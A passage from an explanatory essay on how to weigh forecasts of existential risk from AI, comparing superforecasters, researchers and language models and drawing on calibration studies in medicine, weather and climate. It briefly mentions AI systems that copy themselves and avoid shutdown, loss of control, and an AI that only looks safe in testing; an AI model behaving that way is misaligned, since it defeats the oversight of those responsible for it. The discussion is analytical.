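The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Few of the questions were about AI, so the experts' advantage on those had little effect on the overall score. Many of the others concerned subjects such as climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress, though they had underestimated it in AI. Expecting fast progress in every technology would have improved a person's forecasts about AI but worsened those about hydrogen.

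The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on these short-range questions and the size of their long-range risk estimates, so the results also could not be used to tell who was right about extinction. This is disappointing but not surprising, since someone can correctly predict next year's test scores without knowing whether people will be able to control a superintelligence.

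The results undermine one argument for a low estimate, that advanced AI is very unlikely this century. A superforecaster who said 0.38% mainly for that reason should now give a higher estimate, but the test scores give no reason to change it if the forecaster instead believed that people would keep control of whatever they built. Only the forecaster's written explanation can show which reason applies.

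### The cruxes that the two sides found

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposed views design and carry out together. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned participants, all domain experts, ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The median among the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, was 0.12%. After weeks of reading and discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other.

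The participants then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. A leading candidate was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. One of the best cruxes they found would narrow the gap by only about 5% in expectation, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

There is a mathematical reason to expect such small numbers. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a concerned person at 20% would move to 28% if the AI passed such a test and to 12% if it failed, and thinks the two results equally likely. The average is still 20%. If a sceptic agrees that the odds are even, the sceptic's average won't change either, so neither can expect the gap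 to shrink. A crux can bring two people together on average only if they also disagree about how likely each answer is.

A crux can still matter a great deal once we know the answer. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant to METR's question, but we can't work out from 22 people's opinions in 2023 how much the attack should change anyone's estimate.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups agreed more about a much longer period. They asked about the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low reported well-being. The concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. So some of the sceptics' confidence about this century comes from expecting slow change rather than from thinking AI is harmless. The questions differ in more than their deadlines, so we can't be sure how much of the disagreement is about timing.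 But a sceptic who expects slow change has more reason to change their mind after the AI progress of 2026 than one who thinks machines will always be tools.

The remaining disagreement was mostly over how to reason about something without precedent. Sceptics gave great weight to the fact that humanity has never been wiped out and that dramatic forecasts usually fail, so they wanted strong evidence before raising their estimates far above zero. Concerned participants thought that the arrival of something more intelligent than people was itself a good reason to expect an upheaval. Test scores by 2030 will not settle which starting point is better.

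### Two hundred and forty-one models with one answer

People may hope that AI systems could provide a neutral opinion. On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the general question from the AI Impacts survey, word for word, to language models from 33 developers, five times each. The 241 models in the analysis gave a median of 10% and a mean of 10.2%. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, and their spread was a fifth of the spread among human researchers. They chose loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

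The models' agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had reached their views separately, because developers trained the models on much of the same writing, including published surveys of experts, and then shaped their answers by similar methods. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and they may have relied on such sources in other explanations without saying so. A model that has learned the result of the AI Impacts survey and repeats something close to it adds no new evidence to that survey.

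A standard formula shows how quickly shared influences reduce the value of a large sample. If n answers have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. With 241 answers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 241/121, or about two. At 0.1 it is still fewer than ten. Nobody knows the right correlation for the models' errors about extinction, since we cannot observe the errors, but it is unlikely to be small.

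Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same central estimate but a higher upper end for the plausible range. More capable models may have some information about their own abilities. They may also have been trained on more of the literature on AI risk, or recall it better. Newer models' estimates are closer together than those of older models but no higher, which shared training explains at least as well as growing insight does. Kauk suggests that withholding published estimates from a model's training, and checking whether its answer changes, could help test these explanations.

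The same formula applies to people. Safety researchers read the same books and forums, and many work in the same few organisations. The Delphi panellists saw one another's ratings before giving their final ones. This helps to correct misunderstandings, but it also means that their later agreement is not 272 separate pieces of evidence. The superforecasters may also share assumptions, such as that little will change.

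### How much weight each group deserves

Superforecasters deserve the most weight on questions with a near deadline and many comparable past cases. They deserve less weight than usual on the speed of AI progress, because they were wrong in the same direction on all four questions and again more recently. Their extinction estimates are a good reason not to move too far from a low starting probability because of a story, but the exact figure of 0.38% dates from 2022 and is partly based on expectations that turned out to be wrong.

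Researchers who build AI are better judges than outsiders of what it can do and what might come next, though its progress in mathematics surprised them too. Predicting extinction also requires judgements about politics, war, institutions and human reactions, in which they have no special training. Their survey answers are strong evidence that concern extends well beyond a few campaigners, but very weak evidence that the chance of extinction is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

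Specialists in AI safety and existential risk know the arguments best, so their reasons deserve close attention. Their risk estimates need more caution, because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to choose a career studying it. The estimates are still evidence, just as it is evidence that most people who study volcanoes think volcanoes are dangerous. But a high average among specialists is weaker evidence than the same average would be among people who had studied the arguments for some other reason.

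The language models' estimates should count roughly as one more summary of what people have written. Anyone who has already taken account of the AI Impacts survey should barely change their own estimate on learning that 241 models gave an estimate of 10%.

Readers who want to combine the two groups' estimates also have to choose an average. If the concerned experts' 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% get equal weight, the ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which treats being ten times too high as no worse than being ten times too low, is √(20% × 0.12%), or about 1.5%. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks each group has an even chance of being right, because a 50% chance that the risk is 20% already makes the overall risk at least 10%. Someone who thinks both groups are probably wrong and the truth lies between them could reasonably prefer the lower figure. Since the choice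 of average changes the answer more than sixfold, it is safer to use both groups' estimates when making a decision and check whether the same precaution is worth taking under each.

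## Checking whether pessimism has distorted a forecast

After months of argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Critics often attribute such differences to bias. They argue that worried people choose to study AI risk, hear mostly from one another, and gain money or standing by warning about it. Evidence supports some of these mechanisms but rarely shows how much they distort forecasts, and people who aren't worried have biases too.

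### Who studies the danger and what they hear

People who already fear a technology are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, so a field's average estimate of the risk can be high even if nobody in it has learned anything. Suppose 1,050 students hear about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and 50 of them put it at 30% while the other 1,000 put it at 1%. If half of the worried students become safety researchers but only one in a hundred of the others do, the field will have 25 worried members and 10 unworried ones. Their average estimate will be about 22%, compared with 2.4% among all the students.

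*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), a study of whether faster science is worth the danger of engineered pandemics, gives two reasons to suspect more bias in specialists than in superforecasters. Overly pessimistic people have a motive to study catastrophes, but overly optimistic people have no particular motive to enter forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters who are too optimistic also find out when their forecasts fail, while specialists in catastrophe may never be corrected in this way.

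But people can also join a field because they have looked at the evidence. Yoshua Bengio spent more than thirty years building AI before he became worried about losing control of it, so a gloomy choice of career cannot explain his view. One way to separate the two explanations is to give the arguments to people who did not seek them out. Field tried this on a small scale by randomly assigning AI experts to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Worry rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

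Selection also affects which arguments get developed. People who find the case for doom convincing may spend years improving it, while those who find it absurd usually work on something else and never write down a careful objection. A newcomer then finds that the worried side has a ready answer to every common doubt, and may conclude that it has won on the merits. If 100 people look for arguments on one side and five on the other, and each finds one good argument, even a fair-minded reader will see twenty times as many on the first side.

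Winning most of the arguments is a poor reason for confidence when few capable people have worked on the other side. The winning side may still be right. Biologists, for example, have a prepared answer to every common creationist objection, and they are right. The imbalance in the AI debate has probably shrunk since AI became a large industry, because sceptics such as Thorstad and the founders of Mechanize have now published long and careful objections. Readers can check for this problem by asking a forecaster what the best objection is and how far it lowers their estimate. A forecaster who has considered twenty objections and lowered the estimate for none of them has probably been looking for rebuttals instead of weighing the objections.

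Group identity can also keep people from revising an estimate, since someone whose friends and colleagues all expect catastrophe may lose some of them by disagreeing. Field notes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. One sign of tribalism is that people agree with their allies even on logically unrelated questions. Most of the beliefs that clustered in Field's survey are logically related. For example, anyone who thinks AI will be a tool without goals has good reason to think people can switch it off. The belief that some AI systems might deserve moral consideration has little to do with how dangerous they are, and it was only weakly related to the other answers. So these experts do not seem to have simply picked a side, though people may behave differently on social media than in a survey.

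### Gloom about unrelated disasters

The most direct evidence of a general tendency towards pessimism comes from a tournament question about natural disasters rather than AI. Participants estimated the chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Clancy reports that the third of participants most worried about AI put the chance at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. AI has no obvious effect on the likelihood of these events, so the fourteenfold difference suggests that some people consider catastrophes of every kind more likely.

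The difference could equally mean that the others underestimate the risk. Clancy considers both explanations and thinks excessive pessimism more likely, because specialists are self-selected and their work lacks feedback. The geological record offers another check. Over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, the 0.14% chance given by the people most worried about AI corresponds to roughly one such disaster in 56,000 years, and the others' 0.01% to one in 780,000. The Toba volcano in Sumatra erupted about 74,000 years ago, on a scale that might well kill a tenth of the people alive today. If it would, the people most worried about AI gave the better estimate for natural disasters.

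The difference may also come from how people handle very small numbers. Someone who rarely gives an answer below 0.1% will seem more pessimistic about asteroids than someone who is willing to say 0.01%, but this habit would hardly affect an estimate of 20% for AI.

Even if a forecaster is gloomy in general, that may explain only part of a disagreement. Suppose Anna gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe and 0.14% to a natural one, while Ben gives 0.1% and 0.01%. Anna's estimate for a natural catastrophe is 14 times Ben's. Dividing her AI estimate by 14 to remove her general gloom leaves about 0.7%, which is still seven times Ben's figure, so the rest of their disagreement is about AI. The correction is crude, because gloom may not multiply every estimate by the same amount, but anyone can check for gloom by asking a forecaster about several dangers with known frequencies and seeing whether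 the answers are consistently too high.

Clancy also prefers the lower estimates because participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower odds of extinction from any cause by 2100. Among the specialists, the best fifth of predictors gave 1.1% and the worst fifth gave 32%. This may be because people who understand both sides worry less. But careless participants would probably predict others badly and also give extreme answers, which would produce the same pattern without discrediting careful participants who were worried.

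The other reason is the track record of a group of futurists and biosecurity experts who estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges add up to 2.75 expected attacks, but apparently only one took place. That looks slightly pessimistic. If 2.75 had been the right expectation and the attacks were independent, there would still have been about a 24% chance of one attack or none.

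### Treating every pressure as overwhelming

Faulty reasoning can distort a forecast even if the forecaster is cheerful and has no gloomy friends. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force greater than zero as if it were unlimited. They would then assume that if companies have some incentive to build AI that acts on its own, extremely independent AI will follow almost at once. They would also dismiss a law as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project, or a delay if it could not last for ever. Grace offers this only as a "weak guess" and admits that it may be unfair.

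The essay was mainly a reply to people in AI safety who thought slowing AI was hopeless. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or neglected despite strong economic or medical incentives. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould could kill bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Very few countries have pursued human cloning.

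AI companies face much stronger competition than the developers of penicillin did, so these cases do not show that a slowdown would be easy. Some arguments for catastrophe also don't rely on unlimited forces. The model of an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues, for example, gives very different results depending on how quickly research gets harder. Forecasters can avoid treating a force as unlimited by asking how strong it is and what opposes it. A law that would delay dangerous AI by only three years could still help, for example. If researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a reliable way to control such AI, the delay gives them about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of finding one. Optimists who argue that companies will make AI safe because unsafe products lose customers should also ask how strong that incentive is and what opposes it.

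### Whether alarm pays

Some critics think forecasts of doom are a form of advertising. The timing of Anthropic's share offering gives this view some support, but companies with dangerous products have usually played down the harm they cause. Swoboda and colleagues give the tobacco and energy industries as examples. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which a company that wanted to spread alarm would be unlikely to do.

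Extinction also seems to be a poor subject for a public campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Some investors, however, may hear a warning that AI could overpower humanity as a promise that it will be very powerful.

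The charge has more force against researchers paid by donors who fear extinction, because they could lose their funding if they decided that the risk was negligible. A reader can check whether estimates are lower among people who would gain nothing from alarm, or would lose by it. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he still gives an estimate of 10% to 20%. One case proves little, but comparing many people's estimates before and after they left the field could show how much their funding had mattered.

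### Whether talk of doom distracts from present harms

According to the distraction argument, focusing on a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, faked videos and invasions of privacy. If this is true, it is a reason to talk less about extinction, but it isn't evidence about whether extinction is likely.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, comparing such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports a similar complaint from the journalist Alex Reisner. He heard Bengio warn that powerful AI might one day manipulate public opinion, and noticed that Bengio did not mention the fake videos already doing so. A House of Lords committee called existential fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.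 *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites the committee and adds that the people who set these priorities mostly live in rich countries, while misinformation has already done harm in places such as Kenya.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as a claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets their companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. They find little evidence for this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For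 example, cleaning biased training data might do nothing to prevent a takeover. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so sceptics may suspect a motive here too, though they can check the evidence about the bills themselves.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second,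 they rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. The third used all three measures.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right, the headlines should also have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings changed.

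| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the first or second experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six changes is in the predicted direction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. The first change, an increase of 0.18, was the only one that clearly remained significant after the correction. Participants in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

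These results are strong evidence against the idea that a person who reads about extinction stops caring about deepfakes. But participants rated each danger separately and could worry about all of them, whereas a minister with time for one bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Researchers could study it by tracking budgets and parliamentary time before and after a surge of alarm such as the one in September 2026.

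### The same scrutiny for optimists

Financial incentives can encourage reassurance as well as alarm, especially when making something safer would delay it. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather had damaged the seals in its booster rockets. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the seals argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. An AI company that has promised investors a new model by a certain date is under similar pressure.

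Attachment to one's own work can have the same effect without money at stake. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument, but continued to feel good about his research and kept "looking the other way". When ChatGPT appeared, he first searched for its failures. Within months he had cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between five and 20 years. He found it painful to think that his life's work might be destructive, and he believes that people in this position reach for comforting arguments. He also writes that thinking about his young grandson makes the danger hard to dismiss, and admits that biases probably still affect his thinking.

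Grace mentions some other temptations. People who expect advanced AI to cure ageing may not want to wait, because they could die just before the cure arrives. Others find it painful to side with opponents of technology, or find the project of building a mind too interesting to give up.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments may also produce optimism. In Field's survey, 41% of the experts who knew little about scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was only 0.23. Squared, this is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that answer, and ignorance is a poor explanation for most scepticism.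 The safety researchers, for their part, knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning.

Superforecasters may have a different weakness, which is to assume that things will go on much as before. This assumption is usually right, so it scores well in short-range tournaments. If a certain kind of disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one. After ten years without one, a forecaster who said 0% every year will have a better record than one who correctly said 2%. The superforecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress are consistent with this habit. A reader can check whether a particular forecaster has it by comparing their estimates before and after AI progressed faster than they expected, and asking for the reason if nothing has changed.

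### When a motive counts as evidence

A person's motive for making an argument doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. If a company that sells damp treatment tells a homeowner that the walls are damp and provides the moisture readings, the homeowner can check the readings. If the company says only that there is a 70% chance of damp, the homeowner can check only its honesty and skill, so it is fair to consider its interest in selling the treatment.

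An expert's incentive to raise alarm can change how much their warning should count. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a risk is serious. A disinterested expert would call it serious 90% of the time if it were, and 10% of the time if it weren't. That expert's warning should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 69%. An expert who profits from alarm might also give the warning 90% of the time if the risk were serious, but 60% of the time if it weren't. Their warning should raise the estimate only to 27%. It is still weak evidence of danger, so the reader would be wrong to treat it as evidence of safety.

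The discount should be much larger for an unexplained number like Hinton's "gut feeling" than for Carlsmith's six premises, which readers can examine one at a time. Some discount still applies to the premises, because a biased author may leave out the best objections. Price advises decision-makers in a public dispute to filter out attacks on people's character and motives unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. That seems the right test for both sides. It excludes complaints that a forecaster is gloomy, but allows someone to point out that none of the five disasters the forecaster predicted happened.

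A forecaster's mood is an especially poor guide to their estimate of the risk. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, a LessWrong post, says its writer would probably stay calm even if an unstoppable asteroid were heading for Earth, yet it puts AI in the category of things "worth freaking out about".

### Taking precautions without exaggerating

Olle Häggström (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink*, rejects deliberately distorting estimates of AI risk in either direction, even though every estimate is uncertain and leaning towards the less harmful error may seem responsible. Too much optimism could lead people to release dangerous AI, and too much pessimism could lead them to give up. Häggström once thought Yudkowsky should have expressed more doubt in public to avoid demoralising other researchers, but now thinks it better for Yudkowsky to report his honest judgement.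 If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, a more comforting estimate could encourage a developer to trust an AI that had only looked safe in the laboratory.

Undue pessimism is most dangerous when it is self-fulfilling. If each company or country believes that the others will never hold back, it has less reason to hold back itself, whereas pessimism about the technical problem does not make that problem much harder. Häggström therefore objects to a 2024 report in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, recommended racing ahead. Aschenbrenner was hopeful about alignment but thought Chinese restraint was impossible unless the United States had an obvious lead.

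When one kind of error would do more harm than another, people can account for that in deciding what to do, without changing their probabilities. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%. Bengio recounts that Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while fellow physicist Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. They could have disagreed about this even if they both accepted the 10% estimate.

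A simple rule shows when a precaution is worth its cost. Let C be the cost of the precaution, L the loss it would prevent, and p the probability of that loss without it. Taking the precaution costs C for certain, and doing without it costs p × L on average, so it is worth taking when

p > C / L.

If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, it is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 1/20, or 5%. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 2, twice the cost of the precaution. At 2%, the expected loss is only 0.4, less than the precaution costs. If the precaution removes only half of the risk, the threshold doubles to 10%.

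*Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* also uses 5%, and says that people have no reason to act unless the risk is above 5% without action and below 95% with it. Neither limit holds in general. The lower one should depend on C and L, and the upper one would rule out some useful precautions. Cutting a risk from 99% to 96% prevents as much expected loss as cutting it from 5% to 2%. But the post is right to ask pessimists not to exaggerate, and the rule helps to show why.

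Someone who believes the risk is 8% already has enough reason to support the precaution that costs 1. If they say 50% to win more support, they also make a drastic precaution that costs 8 seem worthwhile, because its threshold is 8/20, or 40%. At a risk of 8%, that precaution would prevent an expected loss of only 1.6.

For extinction, L is so large that even a very small probability can justify some precautions. Price concludes that the bar for taking the risk seriously should be extremely low, and suggests that a risk to the whole species should be no greater than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in ten million. One objection is that anyone could then forbid anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. Even the 0.12% that Rosenberg's sceptics gave for an existential catastrophe is about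 12,000 times Price's limit. Sceptics dispute the higher probabilities, but many would still accept measures with a small C. A worldwide ban needs a stronger case than a safety test does, because its C includes delayed medicines and the danger of giving somebody enough power to enforce it.

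## Learning from pessimism and optimism in other professions

Doctors, weather forecasters and commodity traders eventually find out whether their predictions were right, so researchers can measure whether those predictions were too gloomy or too hopeful. The results don't support a general rule that experts lean towards gloom. Doctors caring for dying patients have mostly been too hopeful, one broadcaster overstated small chances of rain, and people still argue over which way climate scientists err. The causes of these errors are more useful than their direction, because some of the same causes affect AI forecasters.

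### Doctors and dying patients

Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, telephoned doctors who had referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. They compared 468 predictions from 343 doctors with the dates of death, and counted a prediction as accurate if actual survival was within a third of it. Only 20% were accurate, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. The doctors gave these estimates to the researchers, not to the patients, so a wish to comfort the patient doesn't explain the error.

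On average, the doctors predicted 5.3 times the actual survival, but this exaggerates the typical mistake. Predictions averaged about eight times actual survival for patients who died within 30 days, but only 71% of it for the 38 who lived more than 180 days. Anyone with limited information will tend to guess too long for the patients who die soonest and too short for those who live longest. The medians are a better guide. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* lists them as 77 days predicted and 24 days actual, so the doctors were still too hopeful by a factor of about three.

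About three-quarters of the doctors described themselves as optimists, but Christakis and Lamont found no important link between optimism and accuracy. Experience helped more. The quarter of doctors who had practised longest had 63% lower odds of an optimistic error and 78% lower odds of a pessimistic one.

Doctors who had known their patients longer were worse at predicting how long they would live. Christakis and Lamont suggest asking a less involved doctor for a second opinion, and in a commentary printed with the study, the physician Julia Smith admits that doctors become attached to patients and hate to see that death is near. But the only figure reported for length of acquaintance is that the odds of an overly *pessimistic* prediction rose by 12% with each extra year. Attachment ought to make doctors hopeful, so there may be another cause. AI researchers are also very close to the systems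 they assess. The study suggests that closeness can harm judgement, but it doesn't show whether AI researchers would be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Other medical studies vary. The systematic review compares median predictions with median survival and finds overestimates in thirteen cases and underestimates in five, with errors ranging from 93 days too long to 86 days too short. The form of the question seems to matter. In SUPPORT, a large American study, doctors estimated the probability that a seriously ill patient would survive two months and six months. Zhong and Lynn compared those answers with a statistical model's and found no clear bias either way. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked cancer specialists how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would survive. The answers were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the patients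 died sooner than the doctors' worst-case estimate, which was the time they expected 90% to survive.

These studies involved different patients as well as different questions, so the wording of the questions may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, thinking about a group of similar patients probably makes it harder to ignore the bad cases. Someone forecasting extinction by AI has no group of similar cases to consider.

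The prognosis a doctor gives can also differ from what the doctor believes. In a 1975 essay, *Pascal's Wager and the Hanging of Crepe*, the physician Mark Siegler described doctors who deliberately give a family the bleakest possible prognosis. (People once hung black crepe on a house in mourning.) If the patient dies, the family was prepared and the doctor was right, and if the patient lives, the family is grateful and may think the doctor performed a miracle. A doctor who gives a hopeful prognosis may be blamed if the patient dies, so predicting death is safer for doctors whatever they believe.

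Siegler described a strategy but did not measure how common it was. Lamont and Christakis found the opposite tendency in a 2001 study of 300 cancer patients. The doctors privately expected a median survival of 75 days and would have told the patients 90, but the actual median was 26.

An AI forecaster could also hang crepe, predicting the worst to avoid blame. If the disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can say the warning prevented it, and if a disaster kills thousands of people, anyone who called AI safe will look foolish. Fear of blame could therefore make people exaggerate the risk of a survivable AI disaster. It gives them much less reason to exaggerate the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to blame the optimists, and a pessimist who gives a date for extinction can be embarrassed when it passes.

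### Forecasters and small chances of rain

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) evaluates 169,163 forecasts made over 14 months by the Weather Channel, a commercial American broadcaster. When the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right. The forecasters did badly with low probabilities, and many estimates of AI catastrophe are in that range.

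The popular explanation is that the forecasters were protecting themselves from complaints. Robert Sharp's *Tut Tut Tut Looks Like Rain* (2012) quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who points out that people don't mind an unexpectedly nice day but are angry when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that if its forecasts had no such bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". Graph Paper Diaries' *The Signal and the Noise Chapter 4* (2016) summarises a comparison from Silver's book. When the government's National Weather Service said rain was certain, it rained 98% of the time, compared with 92% for the Weather Channel and 68% for local television stations. We would expect this if forecasters who depend more on pleasing viewers exaggerate more, though local stations may also be less skilled.

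Bickel and Kim suspected that the company's software was the cause. The Weather Channel's staff edited a forecast's description rather than its percentages, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the percentages to match. The program seemed to treat all chances below 30% as nearly equivalent, so a 5% chance could easily become 20%. Rose, who also designed software for the company, had explained the process to Bickel and Kim. Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to fix a program whose mistakes don't annoy its customers.

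The bias was also less consistent than the popular account suggests. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million later forecasts. In the warmer half of the year, the Weather Channel's forecasts for the next day gave an average 22.5% chance of rain, slightly above the 21.8% of days on which it rained. Its forecasts for three days ahead averaged 19.2%, which was too low. A wish to avoid complaints would not obviously make forecasters overstate the chance of rain one day ahead but understate it three days ahead. The National Weather Service's forecasts were too low at every range, partly because the researchers counted a blank forecast as 0%.

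Critics who think AI companies or campaigners exaggerate danger to suit an audience are proposing the same mechanism as Silver. The weather studies show that this mechanism is plausible, but also that a motive and a bias in the expected direction don't prove the motive caused the bias. Bickel and Kim had to find out how the forecasters produced their numbers. Readers of an AI forecast can do something similar only if the forecaster explains how they reached their number.

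### Climate scientists and undramatic estimates

Scientists may have the opposite incentive from broadcasters, because colleagues and critics can punish them for a false alarm. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than the models had predicted, while temperatures rose about as much as expected.

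Brysse and colleagues blame the scientific ideal of restraint, which leads scientists to demand more evidence for a startling conclusion than for an unsurprising one. They also describe how scientists can be criticised for raising an alarm too early. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole formed in 2011.

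Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists often expected more severe climate change than the panel's reports projected. Jacob Coxon similarly said that senior people at AI companies chose careful words in public and expressed fear in private.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist whose earlier work Brysse and colleagues had used as evidence, rejected their conclusion in *Science is the Shortcut* (2013). He counted eleven comparisons in their paper, of which five were accurate, five were underestimates and one was an overestimate. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least five of the six errors would be underestimates about 11% of the time (7/64), so chance is a reasonable explanation. The comparisons are also related to one another, which weakens the evidence further. Pielke noted that the panel's 2007 report alone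 contained 2,744 findings. He also cited a former chair of the panel, who had said that the mistakes people found in that report all seemed to make climate change look more serious.

One of the five underestimates now looks much more accurate. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025), the panel projected in 1996 that the sea would rise by almost 8 cm in 30 years, and it rose by 9 cm. The panel had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so other errors must have partly offset this. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (2026) found that regional projections were too high in some places and too low in others.

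The same field can also be accused of overstating risks. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, found that scenarios with implausibly high emissions made up about half of the scenario mentions in the panel's recent reports on the effects of climate change. Kemp, Xu and colleagues, in *Reply to Burgess et al*, argued that counting mentions is a poor measure of how much attention catastrophe receives, and that researchers still study it too little. Both sides could be partly right, because a scientist can use an extreme emissions scenario and still underestimate how fast the ice will melt.

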